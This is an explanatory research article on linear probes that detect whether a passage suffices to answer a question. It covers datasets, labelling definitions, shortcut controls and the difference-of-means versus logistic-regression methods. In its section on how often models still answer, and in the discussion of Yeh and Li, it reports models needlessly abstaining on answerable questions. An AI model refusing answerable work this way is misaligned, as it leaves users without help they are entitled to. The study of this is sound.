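# Linear probes for context sufficiency, and what a single residual-stream direction can show

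## What a context-sufficiency probe is

A context-sufficiency probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a passage contains the information needed to answer a question. Its input is the numbers a language model computes while processing the passage and the question. Researchers build these probes because language models often answer questions even when the passage lacks the needed information, and do so in the same tone as when it is there. In passage-based question answering, researchers usually call a question "answerable" when its context is sufficient.

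*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. One paragraph in the dataset, on conservation law, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph includes what the treaty prohibited but not its name. If a model answers "hunting right and gray whales" when asked what the treaty prohibited and "Bald Eagle Protection Act" when asked what it was called, both answers look equally good, but the paragraph doesn't support the second.

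The question about the name is a real item from the dataset. Crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 questions like it, each about a paragraph that contains a plausible but wrong answer of the right type. Roughly half of the wrong answers that systems gave to these questions in 2018 matched the plausible answer exactly, as did roughly half of people's wrong answers. The right response is to abstain, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. A model may also abstain for other reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a harmful request, but a sufficiency probe concerns only what the passage supplies.

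### What the probe reads

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information to a token from other tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that processes each token on its own. Neither kind of part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total at a token is the residual stream. This way of describing the network comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use it to split a model's leaning towards answering or abstaining into one contribution per part. Up to bias terms, the final vector is

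r_final = r_start + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K

where r_start is the token's initial vector and each c is the output of one attention head or one MLP sublayer.

For a probe, an activation is the vector that holds that total at one token after one layer. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of 500 tokens yields 16,000 activations. A probe usually needs only one, and researchers tend to take it from the end of the prompt, where attention could have brought in information from both the passage and the question.

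A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, which is a dot product. Suppose activations had only three numbers. The question about what the treaty prohibited gives (3, 2, −0.5), the question about its name gives (1, 0.5, 1.5), and the probe's weights are (0, −0.6, 0.8). The scores are then

- prohibition question: 0 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1.6
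- name question: 0 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.9

With the threshold at zero, the probe flags the name question as unanswerable. The first number differs between the two activations as much as the third does, but it doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero. The weights form a vector of length one, which defines a direction in activation space, and the score is how far an activation lies along that direction. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, score activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT the same way, using full-size vectors and a threshold set on validation data.

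The probe is only a weighted sum of activations because a large classifier given the same activations might itself compute whether the passage answers the question. Its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the model being probed. A weighted sum has much less capacity to do that computation.

The reason to expect a weighted sum to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and the weak form covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. That leaves the weak form, which doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is represented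 as a direction, so the success of linear probes for sentiment or truthfulness doesn't show that one will work for sufficiency. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim that a feature is linearly represented is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

If a probe correctly classifies nine out of ten new examples, that supports the claim that the label can be read from the activations. People often also infer that the model has a concept of sufficiency and uses it when it answers or abstains. This is a much stronger claim, and the inference can fail in two ways.

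The probe may be reading something that merely goes along with the label. If the answerable examples come from one source and the unanswerable ones from another, then a direction that separates the sources will score very well. The danger is real enough that whole models fall into it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer or abstain, taking all the sufficient contexts from questions that combine several facts and all the insufficient ones from questions that need a single fact. Afterwards the model answered 63% of the several-fact questions whose context was insufficient, and it abstained on 62% of the single-fact questions whose context was fine. It had apparently picked up a good deal about where a question came from. (That experiment changed the model itself and involved no probe, but a probe fitted to the same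 data would face the same temptation.)

A network's own categories may also differ from the ones the researcher chose. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "white piece" against "black piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who tested only for colour would have misjudged what the network represents. "The passage is sufficient" is likewise a researcher's label, and a model might instead represent something close to it, such as whether the passage contains a phrase of the right type.

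A network can hold information that has no effect on its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, breaking the probe's direction into smaller features and switching off groups of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large groups that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random groups. Much of what the probe weighted therefore had little to do with the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects, where some mid-network tokens influence the count although a linear probe can barely read it from them. Neither experiment concerns sufficiency, but both are good reasons to intervene on a model before saying that it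 uses what a probe finds.

A correlation between the probe's output and context sufficiency is enough to flag unsupported answers, as long as it holds on the user's own data, but it is not enough to explain why the model answered.

### Where the idea came from

Probing is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread to a series of papers from 2015 onwards, in which researchers trained classifiers on a layer's activations to see whether the classifiers could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length.

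In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question still represents the question as unanswerable. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion), on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (built from Google searches) and MuSiQue (whose questions require several facts). They gave each model each question under two prompts. The plain prompt only asked for an answer. The other added a hint that the question might be unanswerable, for instance by telling the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't answer it.

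The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the first token the model generated, fitted to 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples per dataset. The table gives F1 scores for spotting unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged, and 100 is perfect. Each range covers the three models, prompted without worked examples. The last column, calculated from the test set sizes, gives the F1 score a classifier would get by calling every question unanswerable.

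| Dataset | Model's answers, plain prompt | Model's answers, with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Everything "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

Under the plain prompt, the models hardly ever abstained on Natural Questions or MuSiQue, yet the probe scored above 75 for every model and dataset. This finding started this line of work and it holds up, but the probe's margin over the trivial classifier varies by dataset. The margin is roughly 16 to 24 points on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, and only 4 to 6 on Natural Questions, where more than two thirds of the test questions are unanswerable.

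Slobodkin and colleagues compared the probe with one fitted to the model's first layer, which scored between 15 and 48. This is a weak control because the first layer holds a token's vector before any context has reached it. A probe fitted there has no access to the passage or the question, so it could hardly have scored well. The comparison shows that the signal depends on context, but not whether the signal is sufficiency or some cue in the wording of the unanswerable questions. The probes kept part of their accuracy on datasets they had not been fitted on, which counts somewhat against a wording cue specific to one dataset.

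Slobodkin and colleagues also projected the last-layer activations onto three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the axes along which the points vary most. The points formed three clusters: answerable questions, unanswerable questions that the model identified as unanswerable, and unanswerable questions that it answered anyway. The third cluster lay between the other two. They read this position as a sign of the model's uncertainty, which is possible. A firmer conclusion is that the difference between the first and third clusters can't simply be the choice to answer rather than abstain, because the model answered the questions in both.

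### How often models still answer

A clear instruction is still not enough, even though the hint greatly improved the 2023 models. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, counting the same model with "thinking" mode on and off as two. They paired each question with two contexts, one sufficient and one with the key information removed, replaced or made vague. The prompt told the model to use only the context and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient.

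Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the models answered 12% (Olmo-3-7B-Instruct) to 85% (Qwen3-1.7B, thinking) of the questions with insufficient context. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 29% and Gemma-4-31B 23%. Olmo answered the fewest, but it also abstained on 48% of the questions it should have answered. In 35 of the 39 cases, needless answers clearly outnumbered needless abstentions. With thinking on, ten of the twelve Qwen models answered more of the questions with insufficient context, and Qwen3.6-27B went from 28% to 57%.

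The largest hosted models do better but still have the problem. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered about 16% of the questions that couldn't be answered from a radiology report, although both could mark a question as unanswerable. Outsiders can't access the activations needed to fit a probe to either model, so the probe studies use open-weight models. Nguyen and colleagues say those models fail to abstain because parts of the network push towards abstention late and often too weakly.

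To build a probe, researchers label pairs of passage and question, run them through the model and store the activations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, uses one pass per prompt and generates no text. Researchers then fit a direction to part of the data, choose a layer and a token, and test the frozen probe on other datasets and on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. To find out whether the model uses the direction, they add it or remove it while the model runs. These tests should come before anyone uses the score to decide when a system should abstain, stop reading or ask for more context.

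## Defining and labelling sufficient context

Fitting a probe means finding a direction that separates two classes of labelled examples, so the labelling determines what the probe can learn. Researchers have used at least three ways of labelling whether a model has enough information to answer, and the resulting labels differ most when the model can answer without the context.

### Three definitions

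The most common label depends only on the text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place if the question is about a birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a passage with a factual error can still be sufficient, and people can label an example without knowing the correct answer.

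Joren and colleagues also settle several borderline cases. A reader may combine facts from the context but may not add a link that the context leaves out. We can't tell where Bob was born if we know only that his mother was born in New York, but we can if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" leaves the country uncertain, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity.

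Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define sufficiency by the model's success instead. For a question together with some evidence, written x, they use

p*(x) = the probability that an answer sampled from the model, given x, is correct

and estimate it from ten sampled answers. The label is thus a number between 0 and 1, and it differs between models. On the same multi-step questions with the same evidence, the average success rate was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.43 for Kimi K2.6.

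One of Li and colleagues' cases is a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. Given only his history, Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 20% of its answers. Adding an X-ray that showed an obstruction raised this to 40%, and adding a biopsy raised it to 100%. Li and colleagues then used a method they call SuffiCE to fine-tune the model so that its probability of choosing to answer, rather than to seek more information, would match its success rate. Before fine-tuning, that probability was at least 0.96 for this case whatever the evidence. Afterwards it was about 0.5 without the biopsy and 0.97 with it. SuffiCE changes the model and uses its output probabilities instead of probing its hidden activations, but one could fit a probe to the same labels.

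A label can also leave the passage out altogether. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave models of 7 to 70 billion parameters a question with no passage, stored the activation at the question's last token, and then checked whether the model's answer was correct. Their probe predicts that outcome before the model has generated anything. A direction fitted to trivia questions also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, though not on grade-school maths problems. Since there is no passage, the probe can only be picking up what the model knows or how hard the question is. (With a passage in the prompt, the label would become nearly the same as the one Li and colleagues use, except that it would rest on one answer rather than ten.)

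To compare the labels, take a question from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' data, "In which country is Hungerford?" Suppose the model knows it is in the United Kingdom.

| Passage in the prompt | Does the text supply an answer? | Is the model correct with this passage? | Is the model correct with no passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places Hungerford in the United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is about whale hunting | No | Yes if it answers from memory, no if it abstains | Yes |
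| Wrongly places Hungerford in Ireland | Yes | No, if it follows the passage | Yes |

How a model responds to the whale passage depends heavily on how it was trained. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) took trivia questions that Gemma3-27B could answer unaided and added a document retrieved for some other question. The base model still got 89.4% of them right, while the instruction-tuned model got 1.7% right and abstained on 97.6%. Under the text-based label, the context is insufficient for both models, but under the success-based label it is sufficient for the base model.

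Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Memory alone explains many of these correct answers, but not all. Some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess would be right half the time. For others, the context supplied part of the information needed and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question was about the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that remembers those roles can combine them with the list to answer.

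Slobodkin and colleagues, Lavi and colleagues and *Knowing When Not to Answer* all fit their passage probes to text-based labels, which are convenient because the same labels work for every model. But a probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would classify the context as insufficient for many questions that the model would answer correctly, and as sufficient for a question whose passage contains a false answer. Both results would be correct under the definition of context sufficiency.

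### How researchers make the insufficient examples

Most reading-comprehension datasets consist of answerable examples, so researchers usually have to construct the unanswerable ones. Each way of constructing them can introduce a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label but has little to do with sufficiency.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers a paragraph with its existing answerable questions and asked for up to five more that it could not answer. In a sample of 100, workers most often swapped a name, number or date (21%) or used an antonym (20%). One worker turned a sentence about the sea-level projection in a third assessment report into a question about the fourth. Because the same paragraph can come with both answerable and unanswerable questions, the paragraph alone is weak evidence of the label.

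The wording of a question may still reveal that it is unanswerable, because people writing such questions quickly tend to use negatives. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, but questions with these words are a minority. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), classifiers given only the question reached 63% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, compared with almost 95% for a model also given the paragraph. Wording therefore helps to predict answerability, but far too weakly to explain a high score by itself.

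The probe studies that use Natural Questions use a version by Slobodkin and colleagues, which keeps the real search question and changes the paragraph. In answerable examples, the paragraph is the one that annotators marked as containing the answer. In unanswerable examples, it is the other paragraph from the same article that is closest in meaning to the question, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. For example, one unanswerable example pairs a question about when the NBA added the three-point line with a paragraph about a three-point line in indoor soccer.

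The obvious shortcut here is relatedness. A probe could flag the soccer paragraph because it isn't about the NBA, without checking for the missing date. Yeh and Li's results suggest that this cue would be easy to read. In Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B, an off-topic document moved the last-layer activation far from its no-document position, while on-topic documents moved it much less, even if they were unhelpful. Choosing the closest paragraph makes this shortcut harder to use but doesn't remove it. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried something similar in 2018 by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared words with them. The best system of the time scored 83.0 F1 on a dataset with those examples and only 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0.

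Question wording can also reveal answerability in this version of Natural Questions. The test set has 7,719 unanswerable examples and 3,489 answerable ones, so more than half of the unanswerable examples can't be paired with an answerable example that asks the same question. In the original dataset, classifiers that saw only the question predicted answerability with over 70% accuracy, partly because phrases like "which of the following" make no sense without a list of options. Some of those questions may have carried over into this version.

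MuSiQue breaks each of its questions into steps, with a supporting paragraph for each step. Slobodkin and colleagues join the supporting paragraphs to make an answerable context. To make an unanswerable one, they replace the paragraph for at least one step with the most similar paragraph they can find. Deleting the paragraph instead would make every unanswerable context shorter, and a probe could then succeed by measuring length.

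The remaining context has a gap in its chain of facts. A probe might respond to that gap, for instance because a name in one paragraph no longer appears in the next, or it might respond to the amount of relevant material. Li and colleagues found evidence that a model's own confidence depends on how much relevant material it has. They used three-step questions in which each answer leads to the next, and padded the contexts to three paragraphs with unhelpful ones. Before fine-tuning, the model's probability of choosing to answer rose with each supporting paragraph. Given the paragraphs for the first two steps but not the last, it averaged 0.71, although the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. Fine-tuning with SuffiCE lowered that average to 0.16.

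RepLiQA, the last of the four datasets, is meant to prevent a model from answering from memory. People wrote its documents specially, on topics that can't be found on the web. Lavi and colleagues use its own answerable and unanswerable labels. But ruling out memory also removes the examples in which a model knows a fact that the passage lacks, which would distinguish "the passage is sufficient" from "the model is confident". A probe fitted to RepLiQA alone could therefore score well by tracking confidence. The wording of the questions might also reveal which ones are unanswerable. Lavi and colleagues' probe does best on this dataset, with an F1 of 96 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 77 to 83 on the other three. The labels may be cleaner or the probe may be using an easier cue, and they report no text-only baseline that would let us tell which.

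### Checking for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to build minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in what determines the label. *Knowing When Not to Answer* builds them from MuSiQue. Each question appears twice, once with all its supporting paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by a similar paragraph, which must not contain the answer to any step of the question. Because every question appears with both labels, no property of the question can predict the label. The paper also uses SUM, a set of maths problems in which each unanswerable problem is a lightly edited version of an answerable one.

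A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that sees only which words occur in an example, so it tests how well vocabulary alone separates answerable from unanswerable examples. The words are usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many examples. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable example scores above a random answerable one, where guessing gets 0.5. *Knowing When Not to Answer* covers six open-weight models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. On its passage and maths sets, the baseline's AUROC is 0.44 to 0.72 lower than the probe's. The baseline gets 0.48 on the MuSiQue pairs and 0.24 on SUM. Vocabulary does matter in other datasets, particularly those of questions that nobody can answer.

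The 0.24 is well below the 0.5 or so expected from a classifier with no useful information, probably because the random splits put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. A classifier that learns from the first member that a certain set of words means "answerable" will give the same label to the second, which has almost the same words but the opposite label. The paper describes splits that balance the two labels but does not mention keeping pairs together.

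If this is right, the 72-point gap (presumably the one on SUM) overstates the probe's lead. Measured from 0.5, the lead would be about 46 points, still very large. The same effect could be masking a weak word cue in the 0.48 result on MuSiQue. Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of every split fixes this. When related examples share a label, separating them can inflate scores instead, because a classifier can label a test example correctly by recognising its similarity to a training example. Li and colleagues put every version of a problem in the same split for this reason.

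A bag-of-words baseline also can't compare the question with the passage. It gives each word a fixed weight, so its score can't depend on whether a name in the question reappears in the passage. The 0.48 is therefore good evidence that individual words don't give away the label, but it hardly tests whether the relatedness of question and passage does. *Knowing When Not to Answer* doesn't report a classifier that would test this, such as one given the word overlap or similarity in meaning between the two.

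Another check is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. With thousands of coordinates and only 600 examples, some direction will always fit the training data. If the test is sound, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new data, and in *Knowing When Not to Answer* it scores 0.47 to 0.52. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so even a probe that relies entirely on a shortcut passes this check.

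An untrained network provides a more demanding control than the first-layer probe used by Slobodkin and colleagues, which had no access to the passage. Researchers give the same text to a copy of the model with random weights and fit the probe to its activations. Even random weights mix information from the passage into the later tokens, so this control shows how much a linear probe can get from that random mixture without anything the model learned in training. None of the three passage-probe studies reports this control.

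In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) used a fuller set of controls, though for a different property. They probed Qwen3-32B, working as a customer-service agent, for whether the output of one tool call supplies an input to a later one. They kept all calls from the same session on one side of each split.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
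|---|---|
| Activations, with shuffled labels | 0.49 |
| Untrained network's activations, plus the order of the calls | 0.74 |
| Order of the calls only | 0.79 |
| Order, tool names and overlapping text | 0.83 |
| Trained model's activations | 0.87 |

Sun and Kazakov's probe beats the shuffled-label baseline by 38 points, but it beats the overlapping-text baseline by only 4. The sufficiency probes could have a much larger margin over a baseline of the second kind, but nobody has measured it yet.

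Surface baselines can outperform a probe on the dataset used for training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave a classifier embeddings of the questions from a separate model. The classifier predicted success on trivia slightly better than the probe did, but was 5 to 18 points worse on questions about cities. A good score on the probe's own dataset is therefore weak evidence unless the probe also scores well on other datasets.

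Pairs also allow a test of how scores change within a pair. AUROC compares examples from different problems, so a classifier can score well by detecting which problems are hard. Li and colleagues instead take two versions of one problem and correlate the change in the model's confidence with the change in its success rate, which largely cancels out difficulty. Their versions combine pieces of evidence freely, whereas some other work labels growing prefixes of a single text. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.67. The same model did worse on every measure when fine-tuned only on problems with complete evidence, as one would expect if it had learned which problems were hard but had no examples of missing evidence.

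### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of the 100 "unanswerable" questions they sampled could be answered from the paragraph. Swapping paragraphs is riskier because nobody checks whether the new paragraph contains the answer, and choosing the most similar paragraph increases the chance that it does. One Natural Questions example labelled "unanswerable" pairs "Where is the ileum located in the body?" with a paragraph that calls the ileum the final part of the small intestine.

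Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 examples that their probe had misclassified, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from Natural Questions. Half of the examples were answerable.

| Cause of the error | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction failed on a clear example | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The answer was there, but not clearly tied to the question | 3 | 9 | 12 |
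| The question was ungrammatical or ambiguous | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The passage needed its title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

They also report that in 24% of the 50 errors on answerable examples (12% of all errors), the passage doesn't clearly tie the answer to the question. One of these questions is about the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives, and the passage lists five office-holders who receive special office suites. Whether that is sufficient depends on how much a reader may infer, so the error is as much a gap in the definition as a fault in the probe.

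Lavi and colleagues conclude that many of the errors come from the data rather than the method. The counts support this, but the direction itself was wrong in more than half of the cases. The people judging the labels also knew that their own probe had disagreed with every label they reviewed, which may have made them more willing to call a label wrong.

Wrong labels are more common among a good probe's errors than in the dataset as a whole, so the 26 found there do not mean that 26% of all labels are wrong. In Natural Questions, the probes misclassified 17 to 20% of the unanswerable examples, and 11 of the 25 such errors that Lavi and colleagues inspected had wrong labels. That suggests, as a rough estimate, that at least 7 to 9% of the unanswerable examples have wrong labels. The same calculation gives about 6% for the answerable examples. For unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 it gives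 only 2%, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7% in a random sample, so these estimates are probably too low.

Using a language model as the labeller doesn't avoid the problem. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of examples, compared with 81% for a simple search for the correct answer in the context. With only 115 examples, the true figure for Gemini could easily be between 87 and 96%. They also ran the same labeller on MuSiQue questions marked answerable in the dataset, and it labelled about 55% of the contexts insufficient. None of the 115 test examples came from MuSiQue, so it is hard to know whether the labeller or the dataset is right.

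The dataset may be at least part of the problem. Lavi and colleagues print a MuSiQue example, labelled "answerable", that asks which county the chess player Ye Rongguang was born in. According to the sentences they print, he was born in Wenzhou, and a church is located in Yongjia County, "near Wenzhou". Under the rule against adding links, those sentences don't answer the question.

How much wrong labels harm a probe depends on whether they are random. Consider a difference-of-means probe, whose weights are the average activation of the unanswerable examples minus that of the answerable ones. Let a be the share of "unanswerable" examples that are really answerable, and b the share of "answerable" examples that are really unanswerable. If the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical of their true class, then

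measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

With a = 0.09 and b = 0.06, roughly the estimates for Natural Questions, the difference shrinks by 15% and its direction stays the same. The probe would be nearly as good as one fitted to clean labels, though its measured accuracy would be lower because some of the test labels are wrong too. But the mislabelled examples in Natural Questions are unlikely to be typical, since they come from paragraphs selected by a similarity search. Such errors can change the direction, and collecting more data in the same way wouldn't correct it.

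## Fitting the probe by difference of means or logistic regression

Studies of context sufficiency use two methods to fit a probe's weights and threshold to labeled examples. Difference of means computes the weights directly from the average activations of the two classes, while logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the training labels. The two methods can produce very different directions from the same activations, so the choice between them affects how well the probe works on new data and what its weights mean.

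### Difference of means

Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the unanswerable training examples and μ₀ that of the answerable ones, all from the same layer and token. Then

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

v = δ / ‖δ‖

score(h) = v · h

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, h is an example's activation and v · h is its projection score. There is nothing to tune, and whatever varies independently of the label mostly averages out. With 600 examples per class, a coordinate unrelated to the label will typically differ between the two means by only about 6% of its standard deviation.

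Lavi and colleagues compute such a difference at every layer and at several tokens near the end of the prompt, then keep the one that most increases abstention when they add it to the activations. They set the threshold on separate validation examples. Every possible threshold has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of unanswerable questions that it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of answerable questions that it flags. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. A perfect threshold would have an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1, so Lavi and colleagues choose the one closest to that point, which minimises

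distance = √(FPR² + (1 − TPR)²)

Suppose one threshold flags 90% of the unanswerable questions and 25% of the answerable ones, and another flags 82% and 17%. On balanced data both classify 82.5% of questions correctly, but their distances from the top-left corner of the ROC plot are 0.27 and 0.25, so the rule picks the second, whose errors are more even. The rule doesn't account for how common unanswerable questions are in use, or for whether a needless abstention is worse than an unsupported answer.

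Each threshold is meaningful only within its own model. The thresholds lie between −0.40 and 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, depending on the dataset, and between about 14,000 and 40,000 for Gemma-3-12B-IT, mainly because Gemma's activations are much larger. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found a typical activation length of about 40,000 at a middle layer of the same Gemma model, compared with about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

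### Logistic regression

A logistic probe usually starts by standardising the activations, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate. For coordinate j,

z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j

where m_j and s_j are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training examples. The probe then converts a weighted sum into a probability that the question is unanswerable:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

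Here w holds the weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. With y = 1 for unanswerable examples and y = 0 for answerable ones, fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

loss = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the n training examples. An unanswerable example contributes 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. The last term is the L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small.

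The penalty is necessary because, when there are more coordinates than examples, some direction will separate the training classes perfectly, and doubling its weights will always reduce the unpenalised loss. As *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains, the weights then grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives a useful expression for the fitted weights:

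w = (1/(λn)) Σ (y − p) z

The weights are thus a sum of the training activations, each scaled by the probe's error on that example. If the penalty is extremely strong, the weights are close to zero and every example gets nearly the same p. All members of a class then count equally, and w points along the difference of means of the standardised activations. As the penalty weakens, examples the probe already classifies confidently count less, and difficult ones determine more of the direction.

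*Knowing When Not to Answer* follows this procedure, choosing the penalty by cross-validation within the training data from a range covering six orders of magnitude. It computes m and s from the training data only, and keeps those values when it tests a probe on another dataset. Recomputing m would only shift all the scores by a constant, which changes the best threshold but not the AUROC. Recomputing s would change the effective weights, so the probe would no longer be the one fitted to the original data. Within a dataset, these probes reach an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model.

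Comparing a logistic probe with a difference of means requires converting the probe's weights back to the original units by dividing each w_j by s_j. The choice of units can greatly change the weight vector's direction. In a two-coordinate simulation, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) multiplied the coordinate that carried the signal by 1,000. The logistic weight on that coordinate shrank accordingly, and the weight vector turned away from the signal's direction.

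### How the two directions are related

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classification method from 1936, connects the two probes. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ now stands for the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how far the coordinates vary together. No other direction puts the mean scores of the two classes further apart relative to the spread of scores within each class. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data and both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance. Under those conditions, a logistic probe is a difference of means corrected for the covariance.

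The correction usually changes the direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that the direction stays the same exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ changes only its length. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means that all coordinates whose class means differ have the same variance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates the correlated case, in which the probe rotates further from the difference of means as the noise in two coordinates becomes more correlated. The difference of means doesn't change because it depends only on the class averages.

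Correcting for within-class variance can change the probe's direction considerably. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are uncorrelated and normally distributed within each class, and the classes are equally large. Unanswerable examples average 1 higher on both coordinates, so δ = (1, 1). The first coordinate has a within-class variance of 4, and the second has a variance of 0.25. Dividing each component of δ by its variance gives the corrected weights (0.25, 4), which point about 41 degrees away from δ.

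With weights (a, b), the scores within a class have variance 4a² + 0.25b². This happens to be 4.25 for both (1, 1) and (0.25, 4), so both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2.06. If the threshold is halfway between the class means,

accuracy = Φ(gap / (2 × 2.06))

where the gap is the distance between the mean scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The gap is 1 + 1 = 2 for difference of means and 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 for the corrected weights, so their accuracies are about 69% and 85%.

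We can then freeze both sets of weights and apply them to datasets in which only one of the coordinates separates the classes. The variances stay the same, and each dataset gets its own halfway threshold.

| Difference between the class means | Difference of means, weights (1, 1) | Corrected weights (0.25, 4) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original data | 69% | 85% | 85% |
| (1, 0), only the noisy coordinate separates | 60% | 52% | 60% |
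| (0, 1), only the quiet coordinate separates | 60% | 83% | 84% |

The corrected probe gives the quiet coordinate 16 times the weight of the noisy one, which is the right choice on the original data. But suppose the quiet coordinate responds to something specific to those data, such as a swapped paragraph, while the noisy one responds to missing information in general. On a dataset built differently, the corrected probe would then do little better than guessing, while difference of means would do almost as well as any linear probe could.

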